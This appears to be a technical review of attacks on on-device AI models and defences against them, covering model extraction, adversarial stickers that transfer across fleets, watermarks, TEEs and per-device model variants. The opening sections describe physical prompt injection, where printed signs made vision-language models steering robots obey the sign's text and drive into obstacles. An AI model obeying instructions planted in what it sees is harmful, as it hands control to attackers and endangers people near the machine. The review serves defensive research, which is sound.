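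The only physical test used a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed for 87.8% of the photos with a printed sign on the obstacle, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54.3% and 17.4%.

These models made the decision alone. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, said that such an attack would matter only to a vehicle that relied solely on this kind of model. Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying so, but an unnamed source at a self-driving firm also said that no production car is yet controlled that way.

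### Whether one sign works on several models

In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL. They report no test of a sign designed for one model on the other, and they use "transfer" to mean success on new images.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested the same 20 printed notes on three models. They placed the notes one at a time on a robot arm's table and gave each model photos of the scene. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Some notes worked on all three models, including ones presented as official instructions. The team had not tuned the notes to any model, and tuned notes might succeed more often.

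Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They chose the wording of their signs without querying the target models, using an open model to find phrases that were easy to read in an image. On a ground robot, the signs succeeded 80% to 98% of the time across six models. However, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen word, and the signs addressed the robot by the name the researchers had given it.

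Distance would be a bigger problem for a drone. Ling and colleagues' signs worked 67% to 98% of the time at 2 metres, but only 5% to 36% at 5 metres. A sign would have to be ten times as wide and ten times as tall to look as large from 20 metres as it does from 2.

More capable models aren't necessarily safer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, compared 12 models and found that the larger ones were generally easier to mislead with text. Because all these models can read text, an attacker using signs may not need a copy of the target model. GPT-4o runs on its provider's servers, so a drone that relies on it is not using an embedded model for that decision.

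### Models from recovered drones

Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker could buy or capture a drone and reverse-engineer its tracker, but they did not do this. To support the assumption, they cite work on decompiling neural networks, including BTD, which handles programs for PC processors. They also cite a 2023 security analysis of DroneID, the system that DJI drones use to broadcast their position. Extracting a working tracker from a drone would take further work.

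None of the experiments in *FlyTrap*, *Banshee* or *CHAI* used a model from a recovered drone to fool others of its type. The umbrella that worked on commercial drones carried a pattern made with a public model. An attacker with a copy of the drone's own tracker could use the stronger kind of pattern, which hardly transfers between models but brought the hand-carried drone within half a metre every time. The experiments don't show whether armies, police forces or criminals have already used recovered drones in this way, and such groups would have little reason to publish it if they had.

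## Experiments on defences against copying

A maker can try to prevent copying by restricting the answers a device gives or hiding the weights inside it. If both fail, a watermark in the model may help prove the theft later. Researchers usually score these defences by how well the stolen copy performs the original's task, and less often by whether adversarial examples made on the copy transfer.

### Revealing less in each answer

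The simplest restriction is to return only the chosen class, without confidence scores. *PRADA* (2018) measured its effect on classifiers of handwritten digits and German road signs. Seeing the scores raised a surrogate's agreement with its target by at most 3 percentage points, so withholding them does little to prevent copying. The scores had a larger effect on how well adversarial examples transferred. With 50 starting images per class, examples aimed at a particular wrong class fooled the road-sign classifier 35% of the time if the attacker had seen scores, and 25% if they had seen only labels. When any wrong class counted as a success, attackers who had seen only labels succeeded at least 91% of the time.

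Rounding the scores does even less. In *ES Attack* (2020), which trains surrogates on synthetic images, rounding lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 surrogate from 80.8% to 80.3%. Reporting scores for only the few most likely classes lowered it to 69.6%. For handwritten digits, both restrictions left the surrogate slightly more accurate than it was without them.

A defender can also add noise to the scores, but the right class must keep the highest score for the product to keep working. Suppose the true scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the device reports 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The top class hasn't changed, so an attacker can ignore the scores and train on that class alone, known as the hard label. *D-ADD* (2025) therefore concludes that such noise gives almost no protection against copying from hard labels. To mislead this attacker, the device would have to give wrong answers to its user as well.

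### Limiting the number of answers

A cloud provider can cap the number of queries from each account. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar cap into a microcontroller. It uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some ARM chips that sets aside memory and code as a "secure world", which the device's other software can't read or change. The secure world stores a count of past queries and a limit. Each request needs a valid signature and a number higher than the count, so an attacker can't reuse an old request. Once the count reaches the limit, the device refuses to answer until it receives a new limit signed by the model's provider.

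On a development board, the whole system added 0.83 milliseconds to an image classification that took 1.16 seconds. The team tried replaying an old request, exceeding the limit and forging the model's identifier, and the board rejected all three.

The team leaves the choice of query limit to the provider, but for many products no limit would work. Huckelberry and colleagues copied their targets with 50,000 queries. A doorbell that checks its camera once a second makes that many queries in 14 hours, so a limit low enough to prevent the copy would disable the doorbell on its first day. Restricting the query rate doesn't help much, because even this slow board could answer 50,000 queries in 16 hours. A fixed limit better suits a device that answers rarely, such as a medical sensor that someone uses a few times a day.

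### Detecting an attack from its queries

*PRADA* proposes a detector that looks at how queries relate to one another. For each new query x, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query y that received the same label:

d(x) = min ‖x − y‖

With ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Many copying attacks produce a different pattern because they make new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps. If an attacker changes each of a digit image's 784 pixels by 0.1, each new image lies 2.8 from the old one, so the distances cluster at that value. After 100 distances, the detector starts calculating a statistic between 0 and 1 that measures how well they fit a normal distribution, and it raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

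On the digit classifier, the detector caught the method of Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries and a stronger attack after 130 to 140, with no false alarms. Stopping the stronger attack at that point would limit its success with targeted adversarial examples to about 6.5%, compared with 39.3% after 102,400 queries. But the surrogate would already agree with the target on about 83% of digits.

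The detector worked less well on road signs. It missed the stronger attack unless the team raised the threshold, which caused many false alarms in simulated drives. A car approaching a sign takes a series of nearly identical pictures, so the distances between its normal queries are also far from a bell curve. The team suggests responding to an alarm by blocking further queries or by returning the model's second or third choice of class. In a moving car, either response to a false alarm could cause an accident.

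The detector also needs memory to store past queries, about 30 MB for 6,000 road-sign images. That is a small amount for a phone, but Kiri and colleagues' board has 256 KB of working memory in total.

The detector also needs a complete query history, which is hard to guarantee on offline devices. An owner may be able to erase the log by resetting the device, unless the log is in protected memory. The owner can also buy several devices and divide the queries among them, and without a central log, nobody can combine the histories. *PRADA* acknowledges the same weakness for cloud services, where an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

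The team also considered an adaptive attacker who knows the threshold and adds useless queries to restore the bell curve. This made the attacks 4 to 11 times as long. In one attack on the road-sign classifier, the attacker had to add 41,160 useless queries to 6,680 useful ones. These are minimum figures, because the team calculated which distances would evade the detector but did not make images to match them, and several simple ways of making such images failed. But on a device that processes 30 images a second, all 47,840 queries would take only 27 minutes.

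Some attacks avoid the detector without being designed to. It flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images from *ES Attack* because the distances between them were too small. According to *D-ADD*, the detector is also unsuitable for detecting Knockoff Nets, which sends the target model real photographs of unrelated subjects.

### Encrypting the stored model

Encryption protects a model in storage, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it. Sun and colleagues got good results from searching phones' memory for the decrypted models, but Nayan and colleagues did not.

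In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Sun and colleagues' method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the recovered files lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to run them. *THEMIS* filled these gaps by recording the app's function calls while the app used the model. Other apps decrypted their models with unknown functions, and the files recovered from those apps were invalid.

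Secure boot makes it harder to run software that searches the memory. At each start, the device checks a digital signature on its software and refuses to run an altered version. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the approved software or measure the chip's signals. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Huckelberry's team, which found that many strong protections need too much computing power for microcontrollers. The team did find secure boot practical, along with locks that prevent the memory from being read.

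### Disguising the model

Obfuscation leaves the model on the device in a form that is hard to understand. ModelObfuscator, a tool for phone apps, renames the model's parts, hides its weights and adds misleading layers and connections. DynaMO transforms the weights and links pairs of operations so that the correct values appear only when both run. CustomDLCoder replaces the model file with program code. MMGuard instead locks the model to its app, so that a copied file gives useless answers without a key derived from the app's signature.

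Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, collected the published results.

| Tool | Measured effect | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2–59.8 MB of storage | Attackers can observe the model as it runs |
| DynaMO | Attackers extract 52.5% of the weights instead of 98.8% | 28.1% more memory | Half the weights are still exposed |
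| CustomDLCoder | No model file to extract | The maker has to build the generated code into the app | Attackers may be able to decompile the code |
| MMGuard | A copied or altered model stops working | 449 milliseconds more at start-up, on average | Attackers can alter the app's checks |

The group that built ModelObfuscator found its weakness and designed DynaMO in response. CustomDLCoder's output resembles the compiled programs that BTD and NeuroDeX turned back into networks. However, the published tests of those two tools used standard compilers, so the results don't show how well CustomDLCoder would resist them.

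Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out a limit that all these tools share. The disguised program has to compute the same answers as the original, so the hidden pieces come together whenever it runs. A fleet attacker may not need to separate the pieces, because they can query the disguised program freely and train a surrogate on its answers.

### Running the model in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip that protects data while the chip is using it, even from an attacker who controls the operating system. The secure world on Kiri and colleagues' board is one example. Ideally the secure world would hold the whole model, but the board has 64 KB of secure working memory and the small image classifier in the test needs 76 KB.

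Phones have more room, and TZ-LLM runs an entire language model in a phone's TEE. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that it takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin an answer and 1.3% to 4.9% longer to generate the rest. Full protection is therefore practical on some hardware, but phone developers still lack widely used tools for it. Research code doesn't always make up for this lack, since Nayan and colleagues could not reproduce the results of two published designs, MyTEE and Slalom, from the released code.

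Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers of their classifier, which make up about half its size. The board decrypts these layers into ordinary memory and lets no other software run while the model is using them. This keeps the added delay small, but the chip can't respond to anything else for more than a second during each classification, so the method would not work on a microcontroller that also has to steer a drone.

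Leaving some layers exposed helps an attacker. *Amulet* (2025) notes that these layers still contain some of what the model learned. An attacker can keep them as they are and train replacements for the hidden layers, which takes less data than training a whole network.

*TensorShield* (2025) tries to improve the choice of hidden parts by finding the weights that would help a thief most. It was tested with four common image classifiers on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and a HiKey 960. It came close to the protection of a fully shielded model and ran up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE designs. The tests used a larger secure memory than the boards normally provide, and they measured the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate but not how well its adversarial examples transferred.

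### Sending disguised weights to a faster chip

TEEs are slow at the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a network's computing time, so some designs disguise the weights and send them to the device's graphics processor. If X is the input and W a matrix of weights, the TEE can shuffle the columns of W and multiply each by a secret number. The graphics processor multiplies X by the disguised matrix, and the TEE undoes the scaling and shuffling to get XW.

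Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that disguises of this kind reveal enough for an attacker to undo them. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction. If the maker adapted a public model, most columns still point in nearly the same direction as the public model's columns, so an attacker can match them and undo the shuffling. Some designs also add a mask to the weights. But a mask that the TEE can remove with little computation changes only a few weights, or changes all of them in only a few directions, so an attacker can work it out from the rest of the matrix.

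The attack, called Collapse, collects a new disguised version of the same weights each time the TEE changes its secret numbers. It combines these versions, then fine-tunes the result on answers from the device, using less than 1% as much data as the original training. Zhou and colleagues recovered accurate surrogates of models protected by three designs from 2025: ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. ArrowCloak was a response to an earlier attack that matched directions. Its TEE spends about 41% of the running time removing the disguise.

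The team then proposed two new disguises that mix columns and rows. On average, these reduced the surrogate's accuracy to the level an attacker could reach without seeing the weights. However, the team tested them only against the existing version of Collapse, not against an attacker who adapts to them, and it doesn't claim they are secure in general. Three of the four test models process language and one classifies images.

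Purely random noise would hide the weights completely, but removing it would take the TEE as much work as the original multiplication. Some designs save time by preparing the noise in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this shortcut a fundamental flaw and exploits it by combining information from several queries.

The studies by Kiri and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both exclude physical attacks on the TEE, such as measuring its electromagnetic signals, although a device's owner has the access needed to carry them out. The device also still answers queries, so a TEE doesn't prevent someone from using the answers to copy the model unless it limits the queries.

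### Proving theft afterwards

A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner builds into a model, usually preset answers to a set of unusual inputs. The owner can test a suspicious product with these inputs. Suppose it gives the preset answer to eight out of ten. If an unrelated model had a 10% chance of matching each answer, it would match eight or more with a probability of about one in 2.7 million. A fingerprint serves the same purpose without changing the model, by recording behaviour that already distinguishes it from others. Attackers can also use fingerprints, and Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker identifies the public base model this way.

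Owners normally add a watermark during training. THEMIS lets an app store add one to a finished phone model, even though the model's file format can't be edited or trained further. The tool extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new values for some of the weights, and puts the watermarked model back. In laboratory tests, the best version had a watermark success rate of over 80%. The tool worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play.

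The watermark can reduce accuracy by up to 12.8 percentage points when the tool lacks the model's list of classes. Huang, Zheng and colleagues add that a thief may disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or by altering its inputs and outputs. The tool succeeded on 81% of the apps, which also shows how many models an outsider could extract and modify.

Even a perfect watermark would not hinder a fleet attacker, who can keep the copy private and use it to design adversarial examples. The owner then has no product to test for the watermark, and can't tell from a printed sticker which model the attacker used to design it.

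### Whether defences against adversarial examples are missing

The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no paper on defending on-device inference against adversarial attacks, although 6 of its 17 attack papers are about such attacks. It gives a total of 71 papers but lists only 61 as selected, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The other ten may be the earlier surveys it also discusses. The abstract gives the share of defences that address theft as half, and the conclusion gives it as about two thirds. The detailed count is 27 of 44, or 61%.

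The finding depends on how the team sorted the papers. It assigned each defence to one type of attack, even if the defence addresses several. For example, it describes FakeNN, which keeps part of a network in a TEE, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but counts it only under theft. The team also lists ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and CustomDLCoder as defences against theft, while Huang, Zheng and colleagues say all three protect against adversarial attacks too.

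The search also missed papers that didn't use a phrase such as "edge inference", "mobile AI" or "TinyML", which a paper about embedded cameras or cars could easily leave out. In 2019, Song and colleagues proposed giving each device different models to protect embedded vision systems from adversarial examples, and in 2024 Costa and Pinto tested adversarial training on 8-bit models. Such defences exist, but the review is probably right that researchers have paid more attention to theft.

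Results cited in the review suggest that hiding a model's weights could make adversarial attacks much less successful, but that much of this benefit disappears if the attacker can still query the model freely. White-box attacks using REOM, a tool that converts phone models into an editable form, succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. In another study, attackers who trained surrogate models on an app's answers succeeded 67% of the time on average across ten real apps. The two studies used different apps and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

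## Experiments on defences that limit spread across a fleet

Some defences aim to limit how far an attack spreads once someone has copied the model from one device. Most give each device its own version of the model. The attacker can still fool the version they copied, but fewer of their adversarial examples work on other devices. If 7% transfer, a sign that fools the attacker's own car would fool, on average, about 70 of the other 999 cars in a fleet of 1,000, instead of all 999.

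### Retraining on the device

Song and colleagues proposed that each device make its own models after it leaves the factory. The device adds random noise to the factory model's weights, then retrains the model on stored training data until its accuracy stops improving. It does this 20 times, with fresh noise each time. An attacker may have the factory model, the training data and a full description of the method, but doesn't know the noise, and so doesn't know the 20 new models.

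The variants vote on each image, and the most common answer becomes the result. Disagreement among them also signals a possible attack. This works because an adversarial example rarely makes different models give the same wrong answer, even if the attacker designed it to produce a particular one.

The team made adversarial examples on the factory model and tried them on a single new model with the same architecture. The examples fooled the new model 6.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 7.2% for German road signs and 17.3% for CIFAR-10. A single new model would block most of these attacks but would not detect them. With three retrained variants, the device detected about half of the attacks, and with 20 it detected more than 90%. At the best noise settings, the variants' vote was correct for 98% of the adversarial examples on both road signs and CIFAR-10.

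Ordinary images also trigger the alarm. When the team required all the variants to agree, more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images set it off. For road signs, a looser threshold cut false alarms to 4%. In that version, the device asks the driver to identify the sign when the alarm goes off, and the defence succeeded almost every time. But the calculation assumes that the driver never makes a mistake, which is optimistic for someone who is asked about one ordinary sign in 25.

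Retraining 20 road-sign variants took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer that Nvidia launched in 2018. At the board's 30-watt setting, that uses roughly 23 watt-hours, a very small amount compared with the energy needed to charge an electric car. To save time on the road, the device can start with three variants and run more only if they disagree. Depending on the threshold, this approach used an average of 3.1 to 8.4 variants per image and took 20% to 50% as long as running all 20.

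However, these were small classifiers for 32-by-32-pixel images already cropped to the sign. A network that interprets whole road scenes would take much longer to retrain. Each device also has to store the training data, which gives a thief the best possible images for querying the model. The team tested only examples made on the factory model. An adaptive attacker could make variants in the same way the defence does and search for an example that fools all of them.

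### A different copy for each buyer

A maker can also vary the model between copies before selling them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of doing this. This team, led by Jiyi Zhang, is different from the one that described the cross-node attack.

The simplest way to limit spread is to train each copy from scratch with different random numbers. Adversarial examples found on one copy fooled another 5.4% to 7.8% of the time for road signs, and 5.5% to 27.0% for CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. But each copy took 3,800 seconds to train on a data-centre graphics card, so training a million copies would take one card 120 years.

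The team's cheaper method trains one model M and adds a second function R to its scores. R depends on a secret number k that differs for each buyer:

scores for buyer k = M(x) + Rₖ(x), rescaled so that they sum to 1

The added function, called an attractor, puts steep bumps and holes in the scores. An attacker searching for an adversarial example follows the slope into a nearby hole, which other buyers' copies don't have. The best version adds 2 kilobytes per copy and 0.4 milliseconds to a classification that takes 3.5 milliseconds.

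With this version, adversarial examples transferred 0.5% to 8.4% of the time for road signs and 2.5% to 9.2% for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.3% on road signs and from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10. Adding attractors to separately trained models cut transfer further, to at most 2.3% for road signs and 5.3% for CIFAR-10.

The choice of attacks makes these figures look better than they should. All three attacks, including the Boundary attack and GeoDA, search for the smallest change to an input that fools the model. In Costa and Pinto's experiments, examples from those two attacks transferred poorly even between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model.

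The method also assumes that buyers can query their copy but can't read it. The attractor is a separate part of the program, so someone who extracts the program could remove it and attack M directly. M is the same for every buyer unless the maker has trained the copies separately. The team suggests hiding the parameters in secure hardware, so the defence depends on protections that a device's owner is best placed to break.

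### Attackers who combine several copies

Someone who buys several copies can average their scores, so that the bumps and holes partly cancel out. Jiyi Zhang's team tested this collusion attack by running DeepFool on the average and keeping only the examples that also fooled every purchased copy. The rate at which these examples fooled a copy the attacker did not have rose roughly linearly with the number of copies bought.

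Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) address this problem in *Adaptive Attractors*. They found that for images near M's decision boundary, the attack tended to cross that shared boundary instead of falling into a hole, so they made the attractor's strength depend on the gap between the two highest scores. The attractor is strong when the gap is very small or very large, and close to zero in between. With this change, the collusion attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, slightly better than with the fixed attractor.

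DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so the 15% may not hold for an attacker willing to make larger changes. The team also adapted the Boundary attack to use several copies, but it could not handle more than ten. With ten copies, they couldn't tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still rising.

An attacker may be able to train their own models instead of buying the extra copies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a network that identifies file types in Gmail. It runs on Google's servers, but Google had published the model, so attackers were in the same position as the owner of a device. Changing ten bytes of a file fooled the published model about 90% of the time. Retraining the model with different random numbers cut this to 35%. But when the attacker also trained several models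 and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose back towards its original level. Varying the architecture, or the parts of the file that the model reads, made the attack harder but did not stop it.

Google eventually chose to scramble each file with a secret key before the model reads it, using one round of AES encryption. An attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. A fleet would need a separately trained model for each key. Nasr and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on harder tasks. It would probably work poorly for cameras, because vision models rely on neighbouring pixels having similar values, and scrambling destroys that similarity.

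Collusion is a more immediate threat to free apps than to cars, because an attacker can get 40 copies of an app for nothing, while 40 new cars cost more than a million dollars. The attacker could still rent cars or buy car computers from scrapyards.

### Changing the weights and layers

VeilNN is a defence from Yuyang Zhang's team, which also described the cross-node attack. It makes a different version of a finished model for each user without retraining. Their paper, *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, describes two kinds of change.

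The first adds neurons and alters weights. VeilNN inserts groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, such as two identical neurons whose outputs the next layer multiplies by 3 and by −3. It then changes the strength of the layer's response to different input patterns. Any matrix of weights W can be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where V holds a set of input directions, Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the response to each direction, and U holds the corresponding output directions. VeilNN adds random amounts to the singular values.

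The second kind of change rearranges the layers. VeilNN inserts pairs of layers that cancel out, splits one layer into two that run side by side, or merges two layers into one. These operations are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, so they can't stop an adversarial example from working, and any reduction in transfer has to come from the altered weights. The rearrangement is meant to hinder an attacker who compares several versions to reconstruct the original.

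At the recommended strengths, VeilNN blocked an average of 49.19% of attacks across five attack methods, with rates from 43.74% for PGD to 57.71% for FGSM. At the upper end of those strengths, adversarial examples made on one device fooled other devices 45.51% of the time. Examples made on the original model fooled them 80.03% of the time, so a leak of the maker's original model would undo most of the protection.

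### Whether the cosine bound explains the result

Yuyang Zhang's team supports VeilNN with a formula for the angle θ between the best attack directions on two versions. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the altered singular values, then

cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √( tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²) )

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The team states that an example's chance of transferring is at most κ cos θ, where κ is a number that depends on the task.

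The derivation assumes small changes to the singular values, which barely affect the cosine. Suppose a layer has two singular values, both equal to 1, and VeilNN changes each by at most 10%. The versions differ most if one has 1.1 and 0.9 and the other has 0.9 and 1.1. The cosine is then 1.98 / 2.02, or 0.980. It can't be lower for any layer under the same 10% limit, however many singular values the layer has. A 2% drop in the cosine can't explain why about half of the attacks failed.

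The actual changes may have been larger. If the strength setting of 0.6 means changes of up to 60%, the cosine could fall as low as 0.47, although random changes of that size would typically give about 0.89. A more basic problem is that the formula leaves out how the altered layers interact in a full network. In a single layer, the input direction with the strongest effect is the one with the largest singular value. VeilNN doesn't change the directions, so both versions have the same best attack direction unless the changes alter which singular value is largest. The measured protection must therefore come from the interaction between layers.

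### Changing directions instead of strengths

The same team's other defence, BMO, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Mind Your Boundaries*, does alter directions. It treats each row of a weight matrix as an arrow and adds noise to the arrow's direction but keeps its length. For example, the row (3, 4) might become (3.5, 3.57), which also has a length of about 5. The maker does this once, before sending out the copy.

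BMO blocked 68.68% of attacks on average, but this can't be compared directly with VeilNN's 49.19%. In the BMO tests, an attack succeeded only if the model chose the particular wrong class that the attacker wanted, while in the VeilNN tests any wrong class counted. If a car misread a stop sign as a sign other than the one the attacker wanted, the attack would count as blocked in the BMO tests, even though the car had made an error.

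BMO also depends on keeping the original model secret. At its maximum strength, it blocked 89.33% of attacks developed on another device's copy, but only 45.99% of those developed on the original. An attacker with many copies could try to recover the original by averaging their weights. If the noise in each copy is independent, averaging 25 copies reduces it to about a fifth. BMO keeps the layers in the same arrangement, so the weights are easy to line up. VeilNN's rearranged layers are meant to prevent this.

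The BMO team found that the defence still works after 16-bit quantization, which lowered the share of blocked attacks by only about 3 percentage points at a middle setting. They don't describe a test at 8 bits, where rounding could remove some of the small differences between copies.

### Comparison with plain retraining

VeilNN's advantage over retraining the model is fairly small. At the lowest attack strength it blocked 56.9% of attacks, compared with 44.3% for retraining, and at the highest strength 35.3%, compared with 29.8%. The abstract claims an improvement of more than 33% over existing defences, which therefore can't refer to retraining. VeilNN's main advantage is that the maker trains only one model, but the altered models' performance differed from the original's by 3.29% on average.

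Retraining itself gives very different results from one study to another.

| Study | Inputs | Limit on the attack | Transfer to a separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Road signs | Smallest change that works | 7.2% |
| Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Smallest change that works | 17.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, buyer copies | Road signs | Smallest change that works | 5.4–7.8% |
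| Zhang and colleagues, buyer copies | CIFAR-10 | Smallest change that works | 5.5–27.0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Files | Ten changed bytes | 35% |
| Zhang and colleagues, VeilNN | Images | Fixed strength, from low to high | 56–70% |

The tasks and models differ, but the pattern fits the alignment rule, under which larger changes transfer better. Song and colleagues observed this directly on CIFAR-10, where transfer rose as they allowed more distortion. An attacker who wants to fool many cars has good reason to use a larger change, and printed stickers usually involve one, so a maker should not plan around a transfer rate of 7%. In all these experiments, the models received images or files electronically, so the results don't show how the defences perform against a real object in front of a camera.

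### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the shared model itself harder to fool. The developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In practice, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on training images, labels the altered images correctly, and trains on them.

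It scored 0% in the tests of both VeilNN and BMO because every device still had the same model. That score doesn't measure the defence's main benefit, which is that the attacker may not find a working example at all.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured this benefit in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The team simulated 40 participants with MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and had them attack one another. With ordinary training, the shared model classified none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 30% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%.

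The same adversarially trained model was right on 77% of attacked images when the attacker was an outsider who had to use a separately trained surrogate. Extracting the model from a device would therefore reduce that figure to 30%. The team got better results against insiders by combining adversarial training with a personalised model for each participant. These models were right on 48% of images attacked by another participant, but on only 66% of unattacked images.

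The 30% may be too high, because the team used a fairly weak attack of ten PGD steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that when researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, most were over 10 points less robust than their developers had reported. A limited search found no score for an adversarially trained model on a current car or drone computer. The closest results are from Costa and Pinto's 2024 tests on 8-bit models, where adversarial training gave limited protection and greatly reduced accuracy.

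The protection also ends abruptly at the limit used in training. On Magika, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks almost always succeeded if they changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it to below 90%.

### Random answers

Randomised layers randomly change some of a network's internal values each time it runs, so an attacker can't predict its exact response. They blocked at most about 5% of cross-node attacks, because an attacker with a copy of the network can run it many times, average the gradients, and design an example that crosses the decision boundary by more than the random variation.

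Some schemes instead choose a model at random from a small pool for each image. Song and colleagues describe one with three to six models, all of which the attacker is assumed to know. With so few models, the attacker may be able to find one example that fools them all.

Randomness can even help an attacker if the car remembers signs, because a fake sign then has to fool the model only once. If the sign has an independent 20% chance of fooling the model in each frame, the car has an 89% chance of storing it within ten frames.

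### Agreement between sensors

A car can also check its camera against a sensor that works differently, such as radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A printed pattern that confuses a camera usually has little effect on these sensors, so they would help catch the false distances that repeating patterns cause in stereo cameras. Checks that rely on the same camera are weaker; Xie and colleagues got past them by redesigning their umbrellas.

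Two sensors can confirm each other only on what they both measure. Lidar can detect a board beside the road, but usually not which speed limit is printed on it. A stored map could supply the expected limit, but it may be out of date or lack temporary signs at roadworks.

The designer must also decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses 2% of real obstacles and falsely reports an obstacle 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 0.04% of obstacles, but the false-alarm rate doubles to about 2%. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but it misses about 4% of obstacles. Braking on either detection makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle but easier to make a fake one appear, and requiring agreement does the reverse. A limited search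 found no experiment that measured how much either rule reduces the spread of an attack across a fleet.

### Replacing models faster

Frequent updates shorten the time a stolen copy is useful. Song and colleagues suggest that a car could make new variants whenever its computer is idle, for example while the car charges at night, and retire the oldest. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a similar system that answers from a pool of models and regularly replaces the whole pool with one prepared in advance.

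If an attacker needs ten days to extract a model and design a sign, and the maker replaces the model every 30 days, the sign works for up to 20 days of each cycle. Weekly updates would leave the attacker no time if old signs always failed on new models, but the retraining results suggest that many would still work. An attacker also gets faster, because the tools that extracted one version will often work on the next.

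### The cost of many variants

The strongest argument against diversity is that the maker has to test every variant. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a certain dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a maker needs about 30,000 tests without that error. Those tests cover the whole fleet if every device runs the same model, but a fleet with a million different models would need about 30 billion.

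A maker could test a sample instead. If 3,000 randomly chosen variants all passed, the maker could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of variants were unsafe. In a fleet of a million cars, that could still leave 1,000 unsafe ones, and the maker wouldn't know which they were.

Models retrained on the device are even harder to test, because the maker never sees them. The device can check each new variant on stored images before using it. But Song and colleagues' validation set had 4,410 road signs, and even a perfect score on all of them would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.07%. Any rule requiring approval of safety-related software changes would be difficult to apply to a car that retrains its own model overnight.

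Accuracy also becomes uneven. Jiyi Zhang's team found that separately trained CIFAR-10 models had a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.3 percentage points, so about one buyer in 40 would get a model at least 2.5 points worse than average. For their best attractor copies, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with photos of faces, the shared and personalised models both averaged 78% accuracy after adversarial training, but the standard deviation between participants was 8 points for the shared model and 22 for the personalised ones. Some of that spread is probably because each participant had different test images.

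Making each copy different could help investigators trace an attack. An adversarial example made on a copy with an attractor tends to carry traces of that copy, so Jiyi Zhang's team suggests that a seller could work out which buyer's copy the attacker used. The team did not test whether the traces survive printing and photography. To trace an example, the seller would have to keep a record of how each copy differs, and anyone who stole that record could design attacks for the whole fleet.

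## Incidents, recalls and safety rules

Giving every device its own model takes a maker more testing time and often reduces accuracy, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on whether anyone outside research carries out these attacks. A limited search of news reports and US recall filings up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using an extracted model, or an adversarial example designed on a surrogate, against a vehicle or drone. The closest cases come from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have examined captured drones and tried to confuse image recognition.

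### The incident record

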